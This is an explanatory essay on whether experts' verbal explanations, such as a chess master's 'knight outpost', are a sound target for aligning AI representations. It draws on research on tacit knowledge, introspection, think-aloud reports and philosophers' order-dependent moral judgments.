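# Are experts' stated concepts a sound target for aligning AI representations?

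## What it means to align an AI's representations with experts' concepts

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a neural network and a person, encode the same things in similar ways. Researchers measure it to find out whether an AI system "thinks like a human". In fields with recognized experts, they often measure it by searching the system's internal states for concepts that the experts name when they explain their decisions. This method assumes that the experts' words describe how they think, which may be false.

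A chess master playing White looks at a position for a few seconds and wants to put a knight on d5. When someone asks why, the master says, "The knight has an outpost." An outpost is, roughly, an advanced square that a player's own pawn protects and that no enemy pawn can attack. Here White's pawn on e4 guards d5, and Black no longer has the pawns that could chase the knight away. "Knight outpost" is a stated concept, one that an expert puts into words when describing or explaining a judgment. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched a strong chess network for this concept and five others, and took finding them as a sign that parts of the network represent chess as people do.

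### Networks, representations and how to compare them

A neural network processes its input, here a chess position written as numbers, in a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights and combines the results into a new set of numbers, called its activations. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible move. The network that Lomasov and colleagues examined has 18 layers, each with 1,024 activations for every symbol in the input. Nobody assigns these activations a meaning. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the output.

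Some chess programs learn from self-play. They play against themselves, at first more or less at random, adjust their weights to fit the results, and repeat the process with the improved network. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way, without human games or advice. If something like "outpost" appears in such a program's activations, no person put it there. Other networks learn from existing games or from another program's evaluations, which makes a concept's origin harder to trace.

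A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network or a mind encodes its input. Some theorists doubt that intelligent behavior requires representations at all. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, takes a pragmatic view and counts internal responses as representations to the extent that they play this encoding role in the system's behavior.

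Comparing a network with a person is awkward because no unit in the network corresponds to any particular neuron or thought. The usual solution is to compare patterns of similarity, as *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes for images. A researcher could apply this to chess with four positions, which make six pairs. For each pair, the researcher would measure how much the network's two activation patterns differ, as one minus the correlation between them. The person's six differences would come from brain recordings or from judgments of how alike the positions are. The researcher would then rank the pairs from most to least alike, once for the network and once for the person, and correlate the two rankings. A high correlation means that the pairs most alike for the network also tend to be most alike for the person.

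The score does not show the reason for the agreement. A network might place two positions close together because the same squares are occupied, while a master might do so because both call for the same plan. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) criticizes single-number measures in general because they give the degree of similarity but not how or why it arises. It describes a shift toward comparing individual features and concepts. One tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept such as "outpost" from a network's activations. Probing requires a list of concepts, and the obvious source is the experts' own vocabulary.

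### Four things that "the human concept" can mean

The claim that a network has the human concept of an outpost could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Alignment could mean that the AI and the expert use the same word, but this doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing by it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that applied the label "wolf" based on the snow in the background of wolf photographs. It also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point toward a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, a stage in the rabbit's life, or an undetached part of it, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. A chess beginner has a similar problem when a coach says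 "outpost" and points at d5. The coach could mean the square, the knight, the pawns around it or the plan.

Aligning an AI's representations with experts' concepts could mean matching the definition that a programmer or annotator chose. Chess books place an outpost on the fourth to seventh rank, counting from the player's own side. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, used a different rule in its 2020 source code (the software project Debian hosts a copy). That rule stops at the sixth rank. It includes squares that no friendly pawn protects, provided a pawn of either color stands directly in front. It also classes some knight outposts near the edge of the board as bad, if the knight attacks no enemy piece other than a pawn and at most one such piece stands on that half of the board. In the middlegame, an ordinary knight outpost earns 56 points in the engine's units, while a bad one loses 7.

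Programmers do not agree among themselves either. Grant, in *A question about Outpost Knights / Bishops*, asked other engine authors whether a square still counts as an outpost when an enemy pawn could advance to attack it but is blocked by a piece from its own side. One replied that he had always thought the idea should work but had never succeeded with it. These authors judge a definition by whether it makes the program play better, not by whether it matches what players mean. An annotator labeling positions for a probe has to settle the same borderline cases, whether or not anyone records the decisions.

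It could concern the factors that drove the master's judgment, which are facts about what went on in the master's head during those few seconds. Perhaps the master was responding to the pawns around d5. Or perhaps the position resembled a game the master once won, or Black's king seemed to have too few defenders, and "outpost" was the closest accepted term.

Or it could concern the features that make the move good, which are facts about chess regardless of what anyone thinks. Suppose the knight can later jump from d5 to f6 with check and win a rook. Then the move is strong because of that check, even if the master never noticed it. An equally secure knight without the check might be worth little.

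A successful probe for "outpost" shows that the activations carry information matching some annotator's definition. We need further argument to conclude anything about how the master thinks or how good the move is.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The main reason to doubt that experts' words match their judgment is tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does but which the person cannot put into words. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* gives the standard formulation: "we can know more than we can tell." For example, most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but cannot say what they recognize it by.

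Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or a tennis stroke, by relying on many particulars without attending to them. Attending to the particulars instead tends to break up the whole. Polanyi describes how the British police used to build a likeness of a suspect. A witness chose eyes, lips, chins and other features from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. A list of named concepts may similarly fail to capture a master's view of a position.

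Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge can sometimes be uncovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, even though the performer cannot list them. So an outside observer may be able to discover what an expert relies on when the expert cannot say.

It is uncertain how far this applies to chess. Polanyi's central cases involve people who can say little about what they know, whereas chess masters write books and annotate their games at length. Polanyi (1966) also observes, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how to keep balance. This seems more relevant to chess because, on this view, a fluent explanation may still be inaccurate. It may be a post hoc explanation, a reason constructed after the judgment that had no part in producing it.

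The psychologist Gigerenzer, however, points out in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* that many skills, such as tying shoelaces, begin as deliberate, verbal learning and become unconscious with practice. A chess master may well have learned about outposts from a coach's words, and those words may have helped the master learn to recognize them. The word would then be a fair guide to where the skill came from, though not necessarily to how it works now.

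### The argument for using stated concepts

Studies that test networks against experts' vocabulary seldom spell out why the vocabulary is the right standard. A reasonable reconstruction runs:

1. Experts judge well.
2. The words with which experts explain a judgment name what the judgment used.
3. A model that encodes what the words name therefore encodes how experts think.

The claim that experts judge well is the easiest to test, using game results and comparisons of masters' moves with those of a stronger engine. Chess players get clear feedback on thousands of games, so chess is a favorable case, and good judgment in one field does not carry over to others. The game results and comparisons only show what experts choose, and would be the same even if every master explained every move wrongly. Gigerenzer holds that the first move to occur to a chess master is nearly always the best one,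 and that the process behind it is unconscious.

Whether an expert's explanation describes what their judgment used is a psychological question that needs evidence from outside the explanation. An experimenter can change one factor in a situation and check whether the judgment changes and whether people mention that factor. Researchers can record where a player looks, or estimate from many decisions how much each piece of information counts and compare the result with what the expert claims. They can also write down an expert's rules and test whether someone who follows only those rules reaches the same decisions. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because players who read the same books will give the same explanations whether or not those explanations are accurate.

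Even if every expert report is accurate, a network may encode a concept without using it, so showing that it thinks with the concept requires evidence about the network. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns that methods of this kind may measure alignment with concepts that have little or no bearing on how well the system does its task. Researchers can test whether the network uses a concept such as "outpost" by altering the activations that carry it and seeing whether the network's choice of move changes. Even if it does, the network might combine the same concepts in a different way than experts do. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to sorting algorithms, where quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps.

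The claim about words seems to be the weakest point. The connection between an annotator's label and a human mind depends entirely on this claim, which no measurement on a network can test.

### What the target is for

Whether stated concepts make a good target also depends on what someone wants from it.

One purpose is to imitate human thought, for instance to predict the moves and mistakes of human chess players or to test a theory of how they think. For this purpose, the AI's representations need to capture the factors that actually drove the players' judgments. If masters use "outpost" only to explain a move after choosing it, a network built around that concept models how they explain their moves rather than how they choose them.

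Another aim is to let people check a model before they rely on it. How masters think matters less here, but the checker has to understand the term, and the term has to track something the network's output depends on. Such checks are limited because, as *Towards Integrated Alignment* notes, these methods mostly detect concepts that people already know. If a network based its choice on something people have no name for, the check would miss it.

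When the goal is to teach people, a concept can be worth teaching even if no expert ever stated it. Baseball outfielders catch fly balls using a rule of thumb they are not fully aware of. According to Gigerenzer, researchers worked out the rule, and coaches can now explain it to novices. A true statement can also be useless to a learner. Polanyi explains that a cyclist stays upright by steering toward the side of the imbalance, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but nobody learns to ride from this formula. For chess, Polanyi suggests that players enter into a master's thought by replaying the master's games, so they learn from the moves rather than from commentary.

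The last purpose is to raise performance, which depends on the features that make moves good, whether or not people have noticed them. In image recognition, the evidence on whether human-like representations help is mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which training vision models to match people's choices of the odd one out among three images improved how well the models learned from few examples. They also report that better object-recognition models often agree less with human judgments. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with representations very close to or very far from people's learned from few examples better than models in between. The odd-one-out work is encouraging, but people in it only made choices and did not explain them, so it gives little support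 to using stated concepts in particular.

### Why shared concepts might matter for safety

Misreading a chess network might lose someone a game, but Rane and colleagues give a larger reason to care about shared concepts. They argue that AI systems must share people's concepts before anyone can hope to make them share people's values. In one of their examples, which are mostly about humans, a young child sees the same amount of juice in a short wide glass and a tall thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may then fail to agree on a fair division, although both want fairness, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Similarly, if an AI system's concept of "pedestrian" differs from ours, it might agree to protect pedestrians and still fail to protect some of the people we meant.

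A companion paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), formalizes part of this using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The standard method assumes that the person knows how the world works and looks for the reward R that best explains the observed path. The paper's alternative infers R together with T̃, the simplified picture of the world that the person used to plan. In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant instead, and an observer using the standard method would mistakenly conclude that she prefers it.

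The error can be large. The paper shows that the resulting loss is at most the largest mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it, times the largest reward, times γ/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight given to future rewards. This last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Because this is only an upper limit, the paper also reports simulations in small mazes. When the simulated walker knew about the shortcuts, both methods did about equally well. When the walker did not know about them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the standard method was confidently wrong and the joint method was right. In a follow-up test, 100 people saw the same routes and gave answers much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

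This is decent evidence that an observer who ignores a person's concepts will misjudge the person's values, at least in toy worlds. It is not evidence for stated concepts, because nobody asked the walkers to explain themselves. The observer inferred their picture of the world from their routes, so it recovered the factors behind their behavior. The observer also didn't have to think as the walker did, since it knew the true layout of the maze and modeled the walker's beliefs separately.

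That distinction also bears on the word "prerequisite". Muttenthaler and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, state that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to produce matching outputs. The two positions are compatible if an AI system needs accurate knowledge of people's concepts but does not need to copy their internal organization. The main concern is then whether that knowledge is accurate. If a system learned what a chess master values in a position from the sentence "the knight has an outpost", its knowledge would be only as accurate as that sentence.

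## Two theories of what people can report about their own thinking

Whether "the knight has an outpost" is an accurate report depends on how much the master can observe of their own thinking. Discussion of this question still centers on two theories from around 1980. According to one, people explain a judgment by working out what probably caused it, much as a bystander would. According to the other, people can report whatever they were paying attention to, if the researcher asks in the right way and soon enough.

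### Explaining oneself from general theories

Several psychologists had already concluded from research into perception and memory that people are aware of the products of their thinking but not of the process. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, illustrate this view with the example of your mother's maiden name. When someone asks for it, the answer appears at once, but you probably can't say how you came up with it. Nisbett and Wilson looked for evidence that the view also applies to judging, choosing and solving problems.

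Nisbett and Wilson also had to explain why someone who cannot say how they remembered a name will readily say why they like a friend or took a job. They proposed that people answer questions about their reasons by judging what would be a plausible cause. A guest asked why they enjoyed a party considers why people generally enjoy parties, and replies that they liked the people there. The guest uses private knowledge only for a quick check, such as whether their six worst enemies were there.

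The general theories behind these answers come partly from culture, which supplies explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing") and unspoken assumptions, and partly from people noticing which things tend to occur together in their own lives. Failing all that, people may choose a cause that merely seems to resemble the effect. Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people apply these theories to cases they don't fit, not that most of the theories are false. In their view, an explanation is accurate only when the theory happens to fit the case.

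The best-known evidence is Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. In what was presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while studying smell. They guessed that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing what they see first.

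The study shows that people can miss a factor that influenced them, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons they gave played no part. Nisbett and Wilson concede that position may have been only one of several causes, so people may have been right to think another cause mattered more. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows is more informative because it included people who had no judgment of their own to look back on. Women read a long application folder from a candidate for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five facts: whether the folder said that the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then rated how much they liked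 her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. The researchers calculated the actual effect of each fact by comparing the ratings of readers given different versions. They also asked readers how much each fact had influenced each rating, and asked a separate group of observers, who never saw a folder, how such facts would influence them.

The results are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

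| Judgment | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but observers' guesses were also accurate, correlating 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson argue that both groups did well because everyone in the culture knows what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. For the other three judgments, readers and observers gave similar answers, and both groups were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is no evidence of self-observation unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

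### Objections to the theory and to the stocking study

In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a form that no result could refute. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "process" that people supposedly cannot report, and had defined causes in a way that ruled out access to them. Smith and Miller argued that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the data from the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them.

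The reanalysis matters because the experiment was the strongest part of the case. Even without the reanalysis, the correlations in the table look fragile, because each seems to be based on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. Averages also cannot show whether a particular reader knew what had affected her own rating. Coffee on the desk might have lowered one reader's rating and raised another's, and both might have reported its effect correctly.

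The charge that nothing could refute the theory is only partly fair. Nisbett and Wilson said that reports more accurate than observers' guesses would count against it. But they weakened this test by allowing that people may sometimes be more accurate than observers because they know their own habits, intentions and focus of attention. For example, someone who knows they hate being slapped on the back can explain their reaction to a back-slapping stranger better than an observer can. Nisbett and Wilson count this as knowledge of private facts, not access to the mental process behind the reaction.

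Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, that people's answers might reflect what the experiment seemed to call for, and that the comparison with observers was confounded.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the stocking study never tested introspection, because researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decisions, and people might fail to notice it while still being aware of how they compared the pairs. The article also argues that researchers have mistaken reasoning about a decision, or remembering it afterwards, for introspection.

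This may well be a good defense of introspection, but it gives little support to stated concepts. Whether the concept "outpost" produced a master's move is a question about a cause, and people usually ask it after the move. If introspection does not reveal causes, the master has to infer the answer.

Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, described Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but found no empirical research program continuing its work. Later experimenters improved on Nisbett and Wilson's experiments by studying choices whose causes they already knew. The most developed answer about conditions came from a different tradition.

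### Reporting what one attends to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, treated what people say about their thinking as a kind of behavior to explain, like response times or eye movements. To explain it, they modeled how the mind produces a report, using assumptions that most psychologists of memory already shared.

The model centers on short-term memory, which holds the few things, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at once. A person can report these directly. Everything else they know is in long-term memory, and they have to bring it into short-term memory before they can talk about it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might attend to 7 times 45, then to 315, and eventually to 765, and could report each of these. But if they add 3 and 4 along the way, the 7 comes straight from long-term memory, and they can't report how they got it.

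People can report equally little about how they recognize things. The mind matches a sight to a familiar pattern in as little as a tenth of a second, and only the result enters short-term memory. This may explain Polanyi's example of recognizing a familiar face in a crowd.

People also lose information when they report their thoughts after a delay. New thoughts displace old ones from short-term memory within seconds, and storing a new item in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds of processing. A retrospective report therefore draws on an incomplete record, and searching long-term memory can bring up something that resembles the original thought but wasn't part of it.

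As a person practices a task, its intermediate steps also stop passing through short-term memory, so the person can no longer report them. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which then runs perhaps ten times faster but no longer shows its intermediate results. In one experiment they cite, people who had learned to pair items using linking words reported fewer of those links after ten extra rounds of practice. A novice may therefore be able to describe a step that an expert cannot. For example, a chess player who once had to check which pawns could attack d5 may later just see that the square is safe.

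### Why thinking aloud differs from explaining

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization, according to how much work a person must do to turn a thought into speech. At Level 1, the thought is already in words or numbers and the person says it. At Level 2, the person has to translate it into words, for instance from a mental picture, which takes time but should not change what they think next. Level 3 requires further thinking, such as picking out thoughts of a certain kind, describing something the person would not normally attend to, or giving reasons.

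Thinking aloud is meant to stay within the first two levels, and it usually produces fragments. In Ericsson and Simon (1998), *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, a person multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2," then "one forty four," then "let's see." A listener would struggle to follow this, but each fragment corresponds to something the person was attending to. To explain the calculation to somebody else, the person would have to order the steps, fill the gaps and perhaps switch to a method because it is easier to describe.

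There is good evidence that explaining a task can change how people do it. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people solved versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. This effect is useful for teaching the puzzle, but it means that their explanations do not describe how people solve it when nobody asks for reasons.

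Ericsson and Simon also describe a study of skilled judges by Baranowski that is closer to the case of the chess master. Clinical psychologists judged two series of profiles, and the experimenter prompted some of them to explain their judgments during the second series. Those who explained took two or three times as long as those who worked silently. Statistical formulas relating their judgments to the information in the profiles also carried over less well from one series to the other, which suggests that explaining changed the cue weights, or how much each piece of information counted. Ericsson and Simon interpret this to mean that the psychologists normally recognized a type of profile, but reasoned about it instead when asked to explain their judgments.

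This distinction let Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's results while rejecting their general conclusion. They pointed out that many questions in those experiments invited people to theorize. In one study, experimenters told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they thought they had. Participants could not answer from memory, because they had not compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks. The same applies to the job-applicant experiment, where each reader saw only one version of the folder.

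Their complaint that researchers usually asked too late is less convincing. Nisbett and Wilson say that the questions often came within seconds, and in the stocking study the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as shoppers announced their choice. If the shoppers never thought of the stockings' position as a reason, asking sooner would not have helped.

Both theories can fit the data from an experiment Maier ran in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon note that the people who didn't mention the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step,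 while everyone who described several steps remembered the hint. They would expect this if some people recognized the answer and others worked towards it. But Maier also twirled a weight on a cord as a useless hint for some people before giving them the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped, which seems easier to explain with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people pick the more plausible cause.

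### Tests of the second theory

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran an unusually careful test of the claim that thinking aloud leaves thinking unchanged. Twenty-four students each worked on four kinds of problem: anagrams, adding three three-digit numbers, completing visual patterns from Raven's matrices (an intelligence test), and choosing between gambles. In a typical gamble problem, they had to decide which was worth more on average, a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is worth about 11 cents more. The researchers compared students' accuracy when they thought aloud and when they worked silently.

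Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. It had no reliable effect on accuracy in the other two tasks, including the visual patterns, which looked risky because people have to translate them into words. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for the drop in addition, because holding partial sums already strains short-term memory. It does not predict the improvement on gambles, which involve numbers that people can easily say. Russo and colleagues speculate that students may have multiplied more carefully when someone was listening. They concluded that researchers should check for effects by including a silent group, rather than rely on the theory to identify which tasks thinking aloud leaves unchanged.

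A larger body of evidence is more favorable to the theory. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled the results of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, in a meta-analysis. On average, the effect of plain thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). Double and Birney (2019) note in their review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, that procedures asking for additional information, such as explanations, did change performance, improving it on average. They also describe an exception, in which older adults who thought aloud while solving Raven's matrices gained an average of 11 IQ points without being asked to explain anything.

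Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, but the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining seems well supported. The near-zero average doesn't rule out large effects on particular tasks, since a gain of 20 points on one and a loss of 14 on another would largely cancel out. Reports can also be incomplete even when thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, acknowledges that physicians who think aloud can voice only what they attend to, so their reports may leave out automatic steps.

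Retrospective reports did much worse. In other sessions, Russo and colleagues had students solve each problem silently and say immediately afterwards what they had been thinking. When students had only their answer in front of them, they made 4.6 statements per visual pattern, compared with 17.7 when thinking aloud. For addition the number fell from 10.1 to 7.6, and reports of early steps declined much more than reports of late ones. The students seem to have forgotten some of their thoughts within seconds or minutes.

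When students could see the original problem again, they made 13.3 statements per addition problem, more than they made while solving such problems aloud. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign of fabrication. Anyone who can see three numbers and knows how to add can reconstruct the steps, whether or not they remember taking them. The evidence is indirect, because the only comparison was with think-aloud reports, which may be incomplete. Still, the result is worrying for chess, where an interviewer would naturally leave the position on the board while asking the master about the move.

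### What an expert could say about an intuitive move

Suppose a chess master looks at the board for three seconds, plays the knight to d5, and then has to name the concepts behind the move.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, the master will answer from a general theory of what makes knight moves good. Chess culture supplies an excellent one, which includes the concept of an "outpost", so the answer could easily be accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports wherever a culture or profession clearly specifies what should lead to what, especially if people also get continuing feedback on whether they follow its rules. Their examples are auto mechanics diagnosing an engine, and clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose stated cue weights match at least somewhat the weights estimated from their decisions. But they think such experts are reciting rules they learned, and could probably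 have stated the same weights before making a single judgment. We could test this with chess players by asking a second master, who did not choose the move, why someone might play it. If the second master's reasons predict the first master's choices equally well, we have learned nothing special about the first master's thinking from the first master's explanation.

The theory also suggests that the master will miss influences that sound like poor reasons for a chess move, such as the order in which the master happened to notice the candidate moves, and influences that have no convenient name.

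In Ericsson and Simon's theory, what a chess master can report about a move depends on what passed through their attention. If the master briefly thought "no pawn can attack it there," they may be able to report this, especially if they were thinking aloud at the time. If the master recognized the position and the move came to mind, there is no intermediate thought to report. Ericsson and Simon mention that chess grandmasters tend not to voice the information that leads them directly to a move. Asking the master to name concepts, a Level 3 request, makes an accurate report less likely because the master has to classify and interpret the move, and may do so by analyzing the position again.

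In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon are more optimistic about experts. They write that expert performers "have not automatized their thought processes" and that they voice planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud. This seems to conflict with their earlier remark that practice can leave experts unable to report their steps. Both statements can be true if an expert first thinks of a move through recognition and then examines it deliberately. In that case, we could learn a good deal from think-aloud reports about how a master checks a move over several minutes, but much less about why that move came to mind.

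The theories disagree about whether people ever report their thinking from memory rather than by inference, but the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon observe that these are the same things their own model places in short-term memory. Both theories also imply that people cannot observe the step from seeing a familiar pattern to having a response, and that when pressed to explain that step, they will usually answer anyway, from general knowledge.

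Both theories imply that a master who explains an intuitive move by saying "outpost" may be right, but that the master's fluency and confidence are little evidence that the concept produced the move. Asking the master to name the concept after the move, with the board in view, is also close to the worst way to find out whether it did.

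## Experiments that compare stated reasons with known causes

A researcher can check a stated reason by controlling a cause of the judgment, as Nisbett and Bellows did when they varied the facts in a job applicant's folder. If people are randomly assigned to see one of two versions, any difference between the groups' judgments beyond chance must come from the version they saw. A researcher can also estimate the causes from many choices by the same person.

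Later researchers have tested trained philosophers, secretly swapped people's choices, and fitted statistical models to individuals. Their results do not all agree.

### Philosophers' verdicts and the principles behind them

Moral philosophers are a useful group to test because stating the principles behind judgments is part of their job. Many of them have written about the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Many people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man.

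The usual explanation is the doctrine of the double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The man's death in Push is the means of saving the five, while the death in Switch is a side effect. A philosopher can use this respected concept to justify a quick verdict, whether or not it produced the verdict, much as a chess master can use "outpost".

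In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases in varying order to philosophers with graduate degrees, academics from other fields, and non-academics. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
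| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialize or claim competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order affected every group about equally. People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch the same way. People who read Switch first tended to accept it, but many still condemned Push. Whether the two acts are morally alike presumably doesn't depend on which one a person reads first, so few philosophers would accept order as a reason for their verdict.

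At the end, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that among philosophers who read Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine by answering "worse", compared with 46% of those who read Push first. Participants had also read a pair of cases about moral luck, in which the same reckless conduct turns out to be either harmless or fatal. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged them to treat paired cases differently, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to treat paired cases alike. Among ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

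Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that philosophers' skill in such cases lies less in applying principles consistently than in choosing principles to rationalize verdicts they have already reached. If so, many of them used the doctrine to explain their verdicts after the fact. But the philosophers reported only whether they accepted a principle, not why they had judged the cases as they did. Reading Switch first may also have brought the doctrine to mind, and the doctrine may then have shaped the verdict on Push. Moreover, philosophers' endorsements followed the order of the cases for only two of the three principles in the study. The exception was a principle about harmful acts and omissions.

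More seriously, the same researchers did not find the shift in principles when they looked for it again. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order again had a clear effect on verdicts. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. But 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, compared with 62% after reading it second. That difference is small, is in the opposite direction to the earlier shift, and could easily be due to chance.

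Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changes to the questionnaire may explain the failure. They had dropped the moral luck cases, added others, and asked half of the participants to reflect before answering. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research had taken a version close to the original, which is too few to settle the matter. The experiment did show that the choice of examples can change philosophers' principles. Some participants read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, the bystander uses a lever to open a trapdoor under the victim. Asked to compare harming someone face to face with harming someone less personally, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop called the face-to-face harm morally better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. However, reading about a push might also give someone a legitimate reason to reconsider.

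The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in response to a disaster. For example, one program would save 200 of 800 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when their first such problem gave the numbers who would be saved, and 79% did when it gave the numbers who would die. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. One objection is that people may reasonably read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should then have had the same effect on the second problem, but answers there moved closer to an even split.

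There is strong evidence that order and wording influence philosophers' verdicts, but the evidence that philosophers then pick principles to fit those verdicts is only suggestive, and weaker than the 2012 figures make it look.

### The objection from familiar cases

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Rini found the 2012 results puzzling regardless of how good philosophers' judgment is, because most ethicists have taught or written about the trolley problem. Someone who already has an opinion would normally repeat it, and a remembered opinion shouldn't depend on the order of the survey questions.

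Rini considers four explanations. Some respondents may not have been real experts. Some may have rushed through without recognizing the cases. Others may have had no settled answer and picked one only because the survey required it. None of these would cast doubt on the considered judgments that philosophers use in serious work. Fourth, some philosophers' opinions may change from one occasion to the next. That would be a problem only if the philosophers don't realize it, since someone who knows an opinion is unstable can avoid basing a theory on it. Rini cites a 2010 experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which non-philosophers were more confident about the judgments that order affected least.

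Rini also stresses that most philosophers may not have shifted at all. The fall from 70% to 28% implies that order changed the answers of about 42% of them, or more if some moved in the opposite direction.

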